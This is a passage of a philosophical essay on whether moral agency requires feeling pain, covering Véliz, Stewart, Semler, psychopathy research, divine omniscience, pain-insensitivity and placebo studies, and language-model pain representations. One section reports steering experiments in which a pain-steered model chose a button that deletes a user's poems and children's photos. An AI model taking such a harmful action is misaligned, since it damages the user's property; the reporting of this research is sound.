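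Véliz also disagrees with the suggestion that algorithms fail to be moral agents only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. She argues that if a chess program had a moral objection to chess, it could at least shut itself off in protest, and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. She also rejects the idea that advanced AI systems will have "drives", such as self-protection, that could develop into moral motivation. She thinks a being can change course because of a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason.

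In 2021 Véliz could support this by saying that people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it. But people now change language models' answers every day by arguing with them. She could reply that the model still doesn't respond to the reasons as reasons, because it feels nothing, but that assumes the link between feeling and reasons that the objector wanted her to defend.

Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks. She thinks there isn't enough evidence that algorithms feel anything.

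### From feeling to growing a nervous system

Stewart (2024) quotes the pain premise with approval in *The human biological advantage over AI*, which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2025. Stewart goes much further, arguing that AI can never understand what suffering means. On this account, humans understand suffering because the central nervous system connects the mind to the rest of the body and, through it, to the world. Stewart holds that nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system because it has to grow. Stewart applies this conclusion even to a fully self-aware AI, and adds that erasing one might be a mistake but would not be immoral.

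Getting from Véliz's position to this one requires the further premise that only something with a grown nervous system can feel. Stewart's most vivid support for that premise is a description of fear, in which the heart speeds up, the pupils widen, and blood moves from the organs to the muscles. This is good evidence that human fear involves the whole body, but it doesn't show that every possible kind of fear must. Arguments from grounded cognition have much the same gap.

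Stewart also appeals to complexity. A single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains an estimated thousand different proteins, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reckoned that a full analysis of how they might interact would take about 2,000 years. Stewart adds that duplicating the development of human ethics would probably take an analogue computer the size of the solar system, running for several hundred million years. Even if these estimates are right, they show only that nobody is going to build an exact copy of a human being. A dialysis machine does much of a kidney's work without copying the proteins in a kidney cell. Feeling may not be like filtering blood, and perhaps only living tissue can feel, but the number of proteins in a synapse doesn't help us decide whether that is true.

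Stewart borrows a better argument from another writer, who points out that someone could work through a neural network's calculations with pencil and paper. Even if they simulated a whole brain this way, the argument goes, the notebook would not become conscious, any more than a student's physics homework has gravity. Many people share this intuition, and it counts against the view that running the right program is enough for feeling. The argument is weaker when applied to a robot with a real body, because the damage isn't simulated when its arm snaps. The comparison with homework doesn't show whether the robot would also have to be alive for the damage to hurt.

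Stewart's remaining argument is that three billion years of evolution have written ethical impulses into human DNA, whereas a machine could reverse its values "within a processing cycle". That would be a reason to be slow to trust machines, but it doesn't show that they can't understand pain, because a being can understand something and later change its values. Stewart also says that psychopaths cannot really understand other people's suffering. Psychopaths have human DNA and grew a nervous system like everyone else, so on Stewart's own account a grown nervous system isn't sufficient for understanding suffering.

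Stewart defines being "alive" as having a central nervous system of this sort, which is odd, because an oak is alive and has no nervous system. Even for Stewart, then, metabolism, growth and death don't give access to the meaning of suffering, so that access must come from the nervous system. If nerves provide it through the signals they carry and the way they link body and mind, something made of other materials might provide it too. To rule that out, Stewart would have to explain why the material matters, and doesn't do so in the article.

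### Semler's robot

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) rejects the need for feeling altogether. The article comes from a doctoral thesis that Véliz supervised with Alison Hills. Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent, but they aren't able to make it conscious. Semler then considers four abilities that moral agents need and asks whether the robot would have to lack any of them.

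First, the robot has to act for reasons, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler thinks these often involve no feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard usually doesn't either. Some philosophers explain desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

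The robot also needs moral concepts, and pain is the hardest case. Semler separates a first-personal concept of pain, which draws on what pain feels like, from a third-personal one, which people use when they think about someone else's pain, as when a nurse who isn't in pain judges that a patient is. Suppose the robot knows that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, how pain affects what people do, and everything else that belongs to the concept except how pain feels. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to meet them. Its grasp of the concept would be incomplete, but Semler points out that this is true of everyone's grasp of any concept.

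A defender of Véliz might reply that the nurse can use the third-personal concept only because she has been in pain herself. Nurses may learn it that way, but people born blind learn to reason well about colour without ever having seen it. The defender would therefore need a further argument to show that people can learn about pain only by having felt it.

To be responsive to reasons, in Semler's account, an agent must notice what matters morally, count it as a reason, and change its decision accordingly. A man who is bad at reading faces may know that pain is a reason not to do something and yet fail to notice that someone is in pain. Feelings help most people notice, but a person can also find out by being told. Semler thinks it makes no difference how an agent gets the information.

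Semler uses Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in new but similar cases. A robot that felt nothing might explain that a doctor should numb a patient's arm before setting a broken bone because it spares the patient pain, and then see that the same goes for a small child who doesn't know to ask. Neither step seems to require a memory of pain.

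Semler acknowledges that Véliz requires only a little experience, a "kernel of consciousness", but argues that even this contributes less to understanding than people suppose. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness doesn't thereby understand depression, and a depressed person might well be annoyed if they claimed to. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what it is like to be one. Semler argues that in both cases the understanding must come from something other than one's own experience.

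These examples are weaker than the rest of the article. The example of the sad person shows that a little experience isn't enough to understand depression. Véliz could accept this, since she claims only that some experience is necessary. Someone who had never been unhappy would hardly understand it better. People probably worry about octopuses partly because they themselves know what it is to be hurt. Semler concedes that everyone in the examples is conscious, that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the case for such a being is therefore partly speculative.

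Semler's challenge to Véliz is more effective. Anyone who insists that moral understanding requires having felt pain has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand wrongness, and what having felt it would add. Semler describes a zombie that hurts someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no reason not to hold it responsible. Véliz considers much the same zombie and finds it incoherent as a moral agent. They agree about everything the zombie does, so describing its behaviour in more detail won't settle their disagreement.

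Semler still has reservations about artificial doctors. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states and moral understanding. Semler also argues that handing moral decisions to them is wrong, even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Semler thinks an unconscious machine could in principle be a moral agent, but that its lack of consciousness would still disqualify it from some roles in the moral community.

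### Agents made of people

There may already be moral agents that feel nothing. People say that a philosophy department wants to attract good researchers, and they blame a company for financing a project that ruins a forest. According to interpretivism, something has intentions if observers can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. Companies, universities and armies meet this condition, even though they have no brains or feelings of their own. If they are also moral agents, then Véliz is wrong that every moral agent must be sentient. The argument extends to AI. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List notes that groups and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world.

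The usual objection, that talk of what a group believes is only shorthand for what most of its members believe, doesn't fit every group. A small committee can settle a university's position on something most of the staff have never considered. Semler mentions a better objection, which is that a company isn't conscious but its members are. If a hospital knowingly spends too little on pain relief, people may rightly blame the hospital and not just one manager. Yet the hospital can grasp what it is doing because it has nurses and managers who know what pain is.

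A language model's information about pain also comes from the writing of people who have felt it. But none of those people is present when the model answers a patient, whereas a nurse can object to the hospital's budget at the next meeting. So if groups are moral agents, an agent doesn't need feelings of its own, though it may still need the involvement of people who have them.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are callous, have shallow emotions and lack remorse, but they can feel pain, so they have the experiential knowledge that Véliz requires for moral understanding. Véliz believes they still lack moral understanding. She says they can report what other people think is right and wrong but have no moral conviction themselves. She treats this as support for her view, because she claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may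 also be necessary, and only sentient beings can have them.

Studies of psychopaths' moral judgment give a more mixed picture. Many use a test of whether people can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction and treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules were. When they explained why, they mentioned the victim's welfare less than other offenders did. But these men were in a secure hospital, which gave them a motive to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, which made it harder to do that. Prisoners with higher overall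 psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although some of the traits that make up the score were associated with poorer performance.

The later study is larger and better designed, so the evidence leans towards the view that psychopaths can recognise moral wrongs. That fits a distinction Semler discusses between *cognitive empathy*, working out what another person feels, and *affective empathy*, being affected by it. Psychopaths tend to be good at the first and poor at the second. On one reading, they are moral agents who understand perfectly well but behave badly. On another, they aren't full moral agents, because they govern themselves poorly rather than because they lack sympathy. Either way, having felt pain doesn't guarantee moral concern, and people who lack concern may still be able to say which acts are wrong.

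Véliz mentions a finding that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so feeling less pain may make a person care less about other people's pain. But someone who tolerates more pain doesn't necessarily feel less of it, and a third trait such as fearlessness could explain both the tolerance and the callousness. People born unable to feel pain are a far better test of the idea.

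### A God who cannot be hurt

All psychopaths have felt pain, so they can't show whether understanding pain requires having felt it. Philosophers of religion have spent decades discussing a hypothetical case that could show this. The God of traditional Christian and Jewish theology knows everything but has no body and can't be hurt. Even people who don't believe in God can consider whether the idea of such a being understanding pain makes sense. If such a being could understand pain, then understanding it requires neither a body nor having been hurt.

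David Blumenfeld argued in 1978 that it doesn't. Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Nobody fully comprehends fear, frustration or despair without having experienced them.
2. An all-knowing being fully comprehends every concept.
3. An all-powerful being cannot experience fear, frustration or despair, because they involve weakness.
4. So no being can be both all-knowing and all-powerful by its very nature.

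Blumenfeld's examples are emotions, but the argument applies equally well to pain if being hurt is a kind of weakness. Its first line is a stronger form of the pain premise, because it requires experience of each particular state and concerns full comprehension.

Torin Alter, who also defended the argument about Mary, offered three ways in which God might understand fear without having been afraid. God could look directly into the mind of a frightened person. He could know the simpler components of fear and work out what they would be like together. Or he could give himself a false memory of fear. To make this last idea plausible, Alter imagined a sleeping patient who has never seen red. A surgeon changes the patient's brain to be just as it would have been if the patient had seen red, and the patient wakes up knowing what red looks like.

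Nagasawa replies that each of these conflicts with some traditional doctrine. According to these doctrines, God does not depend on his creatures for knowledge, reach it by inference, have a brain that could hold a memory trace, or believe anything false. These conflicts are serious for a theologian, but they don't arise for a machine, which can depend on people, draw inferences, store physical traces and be wrong.

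Even so, Alter's suggestions are of limited use to a machine that feels nothing. It would have no felt components to combine, and a trace copied into it would be just more data unless the machine could have experiences. But the case of the surgeon's patient does show that knowing how something feels doesn't strictly require having felt it. So the pain premise should require the capacity to feel pain rather than a history of feeling it. Véliz could accept that change and keep her conclusion.

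The general principle behind Blumenfeld's first line is that the only way to grasp an experience from the inside is to have it. Keller (2025) finds this implausible in *On Omnisubjectivity*. Someone who has seen a red cube and a blue sphere can imagine a blue cube, and Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could picture the missing shade. But these people have plenty of related experience to work from, as does Véliz's sympathiser who has never given birth. The examples don't show that a being that has never experienced anything could do the same.

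In *Omnisubjectivity*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2023) holds that God grasps your pain the way you do, rather than merely knowing that you are in pain. According to Keller, Zagzebski thinks this would make God a better friend and a fairer judge, and that God could do it through perfect imagination, without being in pain. *Divine subjectivity and intersubjectivity* (2023) adds the condition that only a being with experiences of its own could do this. Zagzebski therefore agrees with Véliz that grasping pain from the inside takes a subject of experience. But this subject doesn't need a grown nervous system, or any body at all, so Stewart would have to reject the account.

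Keller doubts that God needs first-person knowledge of what experiences are like. He says he knows his wife very well, in some ways better than she knows herself, without a first-person grasp of what it is like to be her. A good designer of the world would also have to make sure that injuries hurt and didn't feel pleasant. Keller argues that God could match the right feelings to the right bodily states with very good knowledge from the outside, without knowing from the inside how pain and pleasure feel.

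When philosophers look for a contradiction in the idea of a bodiless God who understands pain, they look at the claim that he understands a feeling he has never had. His lack of living tissue becomes a problem only for particular proposals, such as the implanted memory. That suggests that the meaning of "understanding" doesn't include a link to biology. If there is a link, it is a fact about what can feel, and it needs evidence. The debate about God can't show that any bodiless mind exists, and centuries of believers may have failed to notice a contradiction.

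### Knowing that pain is bad, and knowing how it feels

Craig offers a simpler defence of God's knowledge in *Peter Atterton on the Coherence of Theism*. He takes being all-knowing to mean knowing every truth. On this view, God knows that being human involves feeling fallible, even though he never feels fallible himself. Whether God also has knowledge other than knowledge of truths is a separate question.

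The same distinction applies to Véliz's phrase "what it means to inflict pain". The phrase could refer to knowing that pain is bad and why: people in pain desperately want it to stop, it can crowd out everything else they care about, and it may leave them afraid of the next treatment. It could instead refer to knowing how pain feels.

If Véliz means knowing the facts about pain, it is easy to agree that a moral agent needs this understanding. But the pain premise is then doubtful, because those facts can be put into words and Semler's robot could learn them. If she means knowing how pain feels, the premise is true almost by definition, since nobody can know that without being able to feel, but it is much less obvious that every moral agent needs such knowledge. Her argument works only if "understanding" has this second meaning throughout, so she has to show that a being which knew exactly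 why it shouldn't hurt people, and acted on that knowledge, would still not be answerable for hurting them. The example of the trodden foot is meant to show this, but it will mainly convince people who already believe it.

Her best defence is probably that the two kinds of knowledge are not fully separate. If we keep asking why pain is bad, we eventually answer "because of how it feels". A being that feels nothing can give that answer and be right, but it has to take it on trust from people who have felt pain. This does seem to be a real loss in understanding, because the being is again deferring to others, now on the point that matters most.

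It is less clear how never having felt pain would affect a treatment decision. A nurse considering a higher dose of morphine for a patient has to know how bad the pain is and whether the patient would accept drowsiness for relief. The nurse cannot learn either from remembering a toothache, but can usually learn both by asking the patient.

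## Evidence on understanding pain without having felt it

Some patients can't say how much something hurts because they are unconscious, confused or too young. A nurse has to judge their pain from the injury, their facial expression and the sounds they make. One might expect a nurse who had never felt pain to do this badly. Researchers have tested something close to this by studying people with congenital insensitivity to pain.

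According to MedlinePlus, a US government health site, there are about ten disorders of this kind. People with them can develop lasting deformities from joint injuries and lose their sight from eye injuries that nobody notices. The insensitivity isn't always complete. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a clinical guide, describes one family whose members don't feel many kinds of pain but have felt headaches, lower back pain and the pain of childbirth.

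The review *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* divides empathy into cognitive, affective and behavioural parts, with the behavioural part including actions such as getting up to help. Never having felt pain could weaken any one of these parts without affecting the others.

### Cognitive empathy: judging how much something hurts

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) reports three tests of people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Their ratings of imaginary painful situations described to them didn't differ from other people's, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched film clips of painful events with no wincing or crying out, their ratings were lower and more varied than the comparison group's.

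The first result resembles the findings on blind people and colour. A child who doesn't notice that a pan is hot has to be told, probably many times, so people with the condition may have been told more about pain than most people.

The film clip results are more worrying, because many hospital patients lie still and say nothing. Yet the same people gave normal ratings when injuries were described to them. Perhaps they know that a crushed finger is agony but feel the force of that knowledge less when they watch it happen. A simpler explanation is that the clips were harder to judge, because viewers had to work out from the picture how deep a cut went, while listeners were told what had happened.

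The patients seem to have underestimated the pain. The study compared them with other observers, who could also be wrong about what an injured person feels, but people who have had such injuries themselves are probably better judges of how much they hurt.

Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy saw more pain in both the faces and the clips, while empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that a person can recognise and sympathise with pain without normal experience of it, but might greatly underestimate it when there are few emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to compensate. If that is right, people who haven't felt pain need to care about a victim to see that an injury hurts, while people who have felt it can tell even if they don't care much. Seeing more pain could also make someone more empathic, since it gives them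 more to sympathise with.

These results are evidence against the claim that a person must have felt physical pain to apply the concept of pain reliably, at least when the patient can show or describe the pain. They don't refute Véliz's premise, because people with the condition can satisfy it through other bad feelings. These people also have living bodies, so their success can't show that a being without one would do as well.

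### Affective empathy: being upset by it

In the 2006 study, the patients gave lower ratings and had weaker emotional reactions to the film clips. According to a popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. If so, people whose pain circuits have never worked should respond very differently.

In 2009, Danziger scanned the brains of thirteen patients who cannot feel pain and thirteen healthy people as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain (Jarrett 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). In both groups, the sight of pain activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that scientists had associated with feeling pain oneself. Danziger told Science News that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups but saw the opposite (*I feel your pain, even though I can't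 feel mine*).

Among the patients only, those with higher scores on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in regions along the midline of the brain that help people take another person's perspective. Danziger said that for these patients empathy is "far from automatic", and suggested that they may relate the injury they see to emotional pain of their own. Consistent with this, more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with more physical arousal in the healthy group but not in the patients, so the healthy people's response seems to have involved the body more. Thirteen people are very few for a correlation, though. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, also reports that the region whose activity rose with empathy scores differed between faces and injuries.

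Scans like Danziger's don't show that the patients simulated the victim's pain, even though their "pain regions" responded, and similar scans of healthy people don't show that they do either. In a 2016 study from University College London, researchers scanned the brains of two people with the condition while applying a stimulus that would normally hurt. Both had normal activity across the whole so-called pain matrix, although neither felt pain, according to a passage from the study quoted by NOI Group, an organisation that teaches clinicians about pain. The researchers told Medical Xpress (2016) that the activity probably reflects other senses, such as ordinary touch.

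People can be distressed by an injury they could never have themselves. The review *Pain suffering and the self* discusses research on people born without a limb. In these people, pictures of injuries to that limb activated only brain regions concerned with emotional empathy. The researchers proposed that such people understand the pain by inference. The pain specialist Marco Loggia, commenting on the 2009 study, asked how people feel for a dog that has hurt its tail, and thought the same brain regions might explain it.

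Scans of this kind show only correlations. To test whether a person's own pain contributes to their empathy, researchers have to change the pain and see whether the empathy changes. One way is to use *placebo analgesia*, in which people feel less pain because they believe a dummy pill is a strong painkiller. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues at the University of Vienna gave volunteers such a pill and compared them with people who had no pill. The placebo group felt less pain. They also found another person's pain less unpleasant, rated it as less severe, and had less activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex. In a second experiment, some volunteers also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that these people felt more pain and thought the other person did too.

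The same laboratory then tested how specific the effect was. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, rubbed a dummy anaesthetic gel on volunteers' right hands. To make the gel seem to work, they gave the right hand weaker electric shocks than the left while letting the volunteers think the shocks were equally strong. They preregistered their prediction that pictures of other people's right hands being hurt would affect the volunteers less than pictures of left hands being hurt. They found no such difference in the ratings from the 45 people they analysed, and the insula was if anything more active for right hands.

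An unplanned analysis did suggest that the placebo affected empathy in general. That would fit the 2015 results if the unpleasantness of one's own pain carries over to empathy but its location does not. But this result is less trustworthy than the finding about hands, because everyone in the 2021 study had the gel, so there was no untreated group, and the researchers had selected people on whom the placebo worked.

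Hypnosis gives a similar result in the brain. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, had an anaesthetist hypnotise volunteers so that their right hands became less sensitive. Heat had to be 1.3 degrees higher on average before they called it painful. When they looked at photographs of other people's hands in painful surgical situations, the usual response in pain-related regions disappeared. The volunteers' task was only to spot left hands, and the researchers could not collect ratings of the pain in the pictures, so the study can't show whether hypnotised volunteers thought the hands hurt less or were less bothered by the pain they saw.

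Placebos and hypnosis share the weakness of working through what people believe. Someone who thinks they have taken a powerful painkiller might be more relaxed about pain in general. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this by using a real drug and concealing what it was. They told 35 people that the pills would improve the brain scans. Each person took naltrexone at one visit and a dummy pill at the other. The participants received electric shocks and watched someone who was secretly working for the researchers appear to receive them too.

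The researchers expected naltrexone to make pain worse, because it blocks the body's own painkillers, and expected empathy to rise along with the pain. Instead, people on the drug rated their own pain 0.43 standard deviations lower and felt 0.36 standard deviations less upset when the other person was shocked. Their estimates of the other person's pain fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. A separate test with cold water showed no clear effect of the drug.

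The judgments also fell, though by less, and 35 people are too few to detect so small a change reliably. I would therefore be cautious about concluding that a person's own pain affects how upset they get but not what they judge. The researchers are encouraged that people's own pain and empathy changed together, and a statistical analysis suggested that the change in pain accounted for the change in empathy. But the drug did the opposite of what everyone expected, so it is hard to be confident about how it worked. A drug that slightly dulled all unpleasant feelings would have produced much the same pattern.

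Every volunteer in these experiments had also felt pain since childhood, and reducing their pain for an hour doesn't erase what they have learned from it. So even if the Vienna group is right that people ordinarily draw on their own pain when they feel for others, it doesn't follow that they have to. The people born without pain seem to feel for others by some other means, which is slower, and less reliable when the victim shows no distress.

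### Helping

Being less upset by someone's pain would matter more to patients if it also made people less willing to help. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave 45 people a dummy painkiller and compared them with 45 who had none. In each of 75 choices, participants could rest and let another person supposedly get six painful shocks, or squeeze a handgrip to spare that person between one and five of them. The squeeze took between 30 and 70 percent of the participant's full strength. The other person was again working with the researchers and never received shocks.

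The placebo group chose to help less often when their effort would spare the other person the least, and they squeezed less hard when they did help. The effect on choices was fairly modest, and participants still knew that the shocks hurt because they had felt them earlier in the session.

It is less clear why the placebo group helped less. Across all 90 people, those who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more, and in the researchers' statistical model this unpleasantness accounted for the whole effect of the placebo on choices. But the two groups' empathy ratings didn't differ, unlike in 2015. If the pill made people less helpful by making them less upset, the group that took it should have been less upset. Perhaps the ratings were too crude to detect this, or the pill worked in some other way.

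Danziger's studies didn't measure helping, so they don't show whether people born unable to feel pain help others less. Someone who notices less pain in a silent patient will presumably offer less relief, however kind they are. A hospital could reduce that error of judgment with a checklist of injuries that usually need morphine. The checklist would help less with a nurse who sees the pain but doesn't care enough to act on it.

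### When a person has a lot of pain

People who live with chronic pain may be less empathetic than healthy people, whereas we might expect the opposite if understanding pain depended on having felt it. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) compared fifteen people who had a spinal cord injury and chronic pain with fifteen healthy people. On a standard empathy questionnaire, the injured group averaged 55.1 and the healthy group 67.6. The injured group scored lower on taking other people's perspectives (16.4 against 20.6) and on sympathetic concern (16.7 against 20.4), but not clearly lower on becoming distressed. The more unpleasant their long-term pain had been, the less concern they reported.

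Both groups looked at pictures of a hand being touched by either a needle or a cotton bud, and correctly said whether the touch was painful about 96 percent of the time. The injured group took longer to judge the needle pictures, about 0.94 seconds compared with 0.79 for the other group. The researchers see the delay as a sign of a weaker reaction to other people's pain.

Everyone in the injured group had both an injury and chronic pain, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Participants also filled in the questionnaire about themselves, and someone worn out by pain may rate themselves more harshly. Galli and colleagues mention a 2019 study that found higher perspective-taking scores in people with spinal cord injuries, though it did not take chronic pain into account. By contrast, *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* cites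 research in which people with chronic low back pain also had lower cognitive empathy scores and felt less discomfort when watching painful events.

Pain can plausibly leave a person with less attention for other people, though the evidence is thin. If so, past pain and present pain would have different effects. Having once broken a leg may help a nurse see more quickly what a fracture patient needs, but a bad toothache may make the same nurse slower to see it.

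### Representations of pain in language models

Researchers have also studied how language models use the concept of pain, and what happens inside a model when it does so.

An early study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), adapted a method from animal research into a text game for nine language models. If an animal tolerates a colder place to get better food, but only down to a certain temperature, that is some evidence that the cold feels bad to it. In the game, a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points, but the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was mild and switched to a lower number once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided 3 however mild the stated pain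 was.

The "penalty" was only a sentence in the prompt, so no choice caused any pain. A person who had never been hurt could play the game just as well by knowing that a pain of 9 is worse than a pain of 2 and that people will give up a point to avoid the worse one. Keeling and colleagues said they didn't intend the game as a test of sentience. They thought it suggested that some models represent in detail how pain motivates people, which is part of having the concept of pain.

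Two years later, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) examined the models' internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and reworks them in many steps, called layers, before it produces a word. Researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers, called a *direction*, that goes with a particular topic or emotion. They can measure how strong the pattern is, and they can also strengthen it while the model is running, which is called *steering*.

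To find a direction for pain, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences. Half described pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure as well as physical injury. The other half described things that share some feature with pain but don't involve it, such as fear without harm, anger, bad news about the world, or the feeling of sunlight on skin. They calculated the direction by averaging a model's numbers over the first half, subtracting the average over the second half, and removing the main patterns of variation among the painless sentences.

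The researchers found such a direction in all 25 models they tested, which came from five families of models that anyone can download. In every model, the direction ranks a randomly chosen pain sentence above a randomly chosen painless one at least 93 percent of the time. The researchers also wrote sentences about injuries in which the person explicitly feels no pain. These ranked well below the pain sentences, though above the other painless ones. So the models mostly distinguish being injured from feeling pain, a distinction that people with congenital insensitivity to pain live with because they can be injured without feeling pain.

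This is good evidence of having the concept, or a large part of it, but separating the two sets of sentences isn't very hard. Much simpler programs that only record which words tend to occur near each other also did it fairly well, scoring 84 to 88 percent on sentences they hadn't used to find the pattern. Those programs did not reproduce the next result.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran 420 short conversations through the models. The pain direction was strongest when the user was attacking the model, for example by manipulating it or repeatedly rejecting its work, and weak when the user was suffering. Conversations in which the user had a kidney stone or a broken arm produced the lowest reading of all 21 types, lower even than small talk. The readings for fear and negative emotion did rise when the user suffered, so the models still represented the user's distress. The researchers interpret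 the contrast as a sign that the pain direction concerns pain as one's own. They acknowledge that it might instead track the pain of whoever is about to speak, which in these conversations was always the model. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested three of the models and found the contrast in some early and middle layers but the opposite in late ones.

When the researchers steered a model by adding the pain direction while it completed a dull sentence, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, it began to write that it was trapped, then worthless, then a failure. It hardly ever mentioned a body. They also trained three versions of the model Qwen 2.5 to stop answering that an AI has no feelings, then gave them a choice between two buttons. Without steering, the middle-sized version never chose a button described as deleting the user's poems and the photos of their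 children when the other button did nothing. With the pain direction added, it chose that button 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a random direction of the same strength. When the other button turned on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 83 percent of the time with the pain direction and 10 percent with the sadness direction.

Steering made the model less likely to choose relief, although one would expect a model in pain to try to make the pain stop, as animals do when they dose themselves with painkillers. Given a button that would relieve its pain and one that did nothing, the model chose relief 56 percent of the time with steering and 86 percent without it. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, the steered model often named the harmful one both times. So the steering seems to have disrupted the model's choices rather than motivated them. Tagliabue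 and colleagues point out that animals in inescapable pain may also stop trying to escape, and suggest that the direction could correspond to something like that. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since both seeking relief and failing to seek it would count as evidence for it.

Ferrara also tested whether models could tell that something had happened to them, by adding the same direction while they did neutral tasks and then asking what, if anything, had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. When the direction stayed on during the question, at about its original strength, answers named pain at most 1.9 percent of the time. Yet a simple program reading the model's internal numbers could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly, and two smaller models reported the state without error after Ferrara trained them to do so. Trained denial of feelings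 doesn't explain the failure to report pain, because models with that habit removed didn't report it either.

A person in severe pain usually knows it, so this is some evidence that the direction doesn't work as pain does in people. It is weak evidence that the models feel nothing, because a model might be unable to report a state it is in, just as a newborn can't report pain. The training result is also a reason for caution when a model does report pain. If a model can learn to say "pain" whenever a certain pattern is present, its report shows that it can detect the pattern, but not whether it feels pain.

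Tagliabue and colleagues raise two further possibilities. Steering might make the model write as a character in pain, as a novelist might, or the direction might represent a concept that the model uses only for its own pain, and using that concept is different from being in pain. Either possibility would explain the model's extensive self-reproach without requiring it to feel anything. If philosophical zombies are conceivable, even a state that did everything pain does might not be felt.

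The London scans show how hard it is to infer a feeling from an internal pattern, even in humans. For years researchers inferred pain from activity in the pain matrix, until they found the same activity in two people who said that nothing hurt. Those two could be believed because they were adults who could describe their other sensations and had no reason to lie. So far, no language model has given a report that can be believed on similar grounds.

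## Disability: what outsiders get wrong and what testimony can supply

Pain is a feeling, so it makes sense to ask whether someone who has never had it can understand it. But disability covers many different experiences, including those of paraplegia, deafness, epilepsy and depression. Someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood may know no more than anyone else about going blind. Almost everyone, including most disabled people, is therefore an outsider to most disabilities.

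### What disability is

The *medical model* attributes the limits that disabled people face to their *impairments*, meaning the differences in their bodies or minds, while the *social model* attributes those limits to society. If a woman who uses a wheelchair can't get into a library with steps, the cause is her legs on the medical model and the steps on the social model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* quotes the best-known statement of the social model, which a British activist group published in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people". Hardly anyone defends the medical model outright, but doctors and bioethicists often slip into it by overlooking a patient's surroundings.

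Critics reply that the strongest versions of the social model understate what impairments do by themselves. For example, a ramp doesn't relieve the pain of arthritis. The World Health Organization's 2001 definition combines the medical and social models, treating disability as an interaction between a person's health and their circumstances. In 2000, John Swain and Sally French proposed an affirmative model, which describes disability as a different way of living, with advantages as well as disadvantages, and rejects the assumption that it is basically a problem.

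The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes holds that a physical disability doesn't by itself make a person better or worse off than other people, though it may be good or bad for them in combination with the rest of their life. This is her *mere-difference view*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), she sets aside the harm done by *ableism* (prejudice and discrimination against disabled people) and accepts that some disabilities may be bad in themselves.

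A popular objection to the view that disability is only a difference is that it would make causing a disability as acceptable as curing one. Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, argues that this doesn't follow. Disabling someone without their consent interferes with their life, they may dislike the result, and even a person who ends up content has to go through a hard adjustment. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu answer that causing disability still seems wrong when none of these reasons applies. Barnes suspects that it seems wrong only to people who already think disability is bad. Intuitions are unlikely to settle this, so it helps to look at how disabled people's lives go.

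### What a diagnosis leaves out

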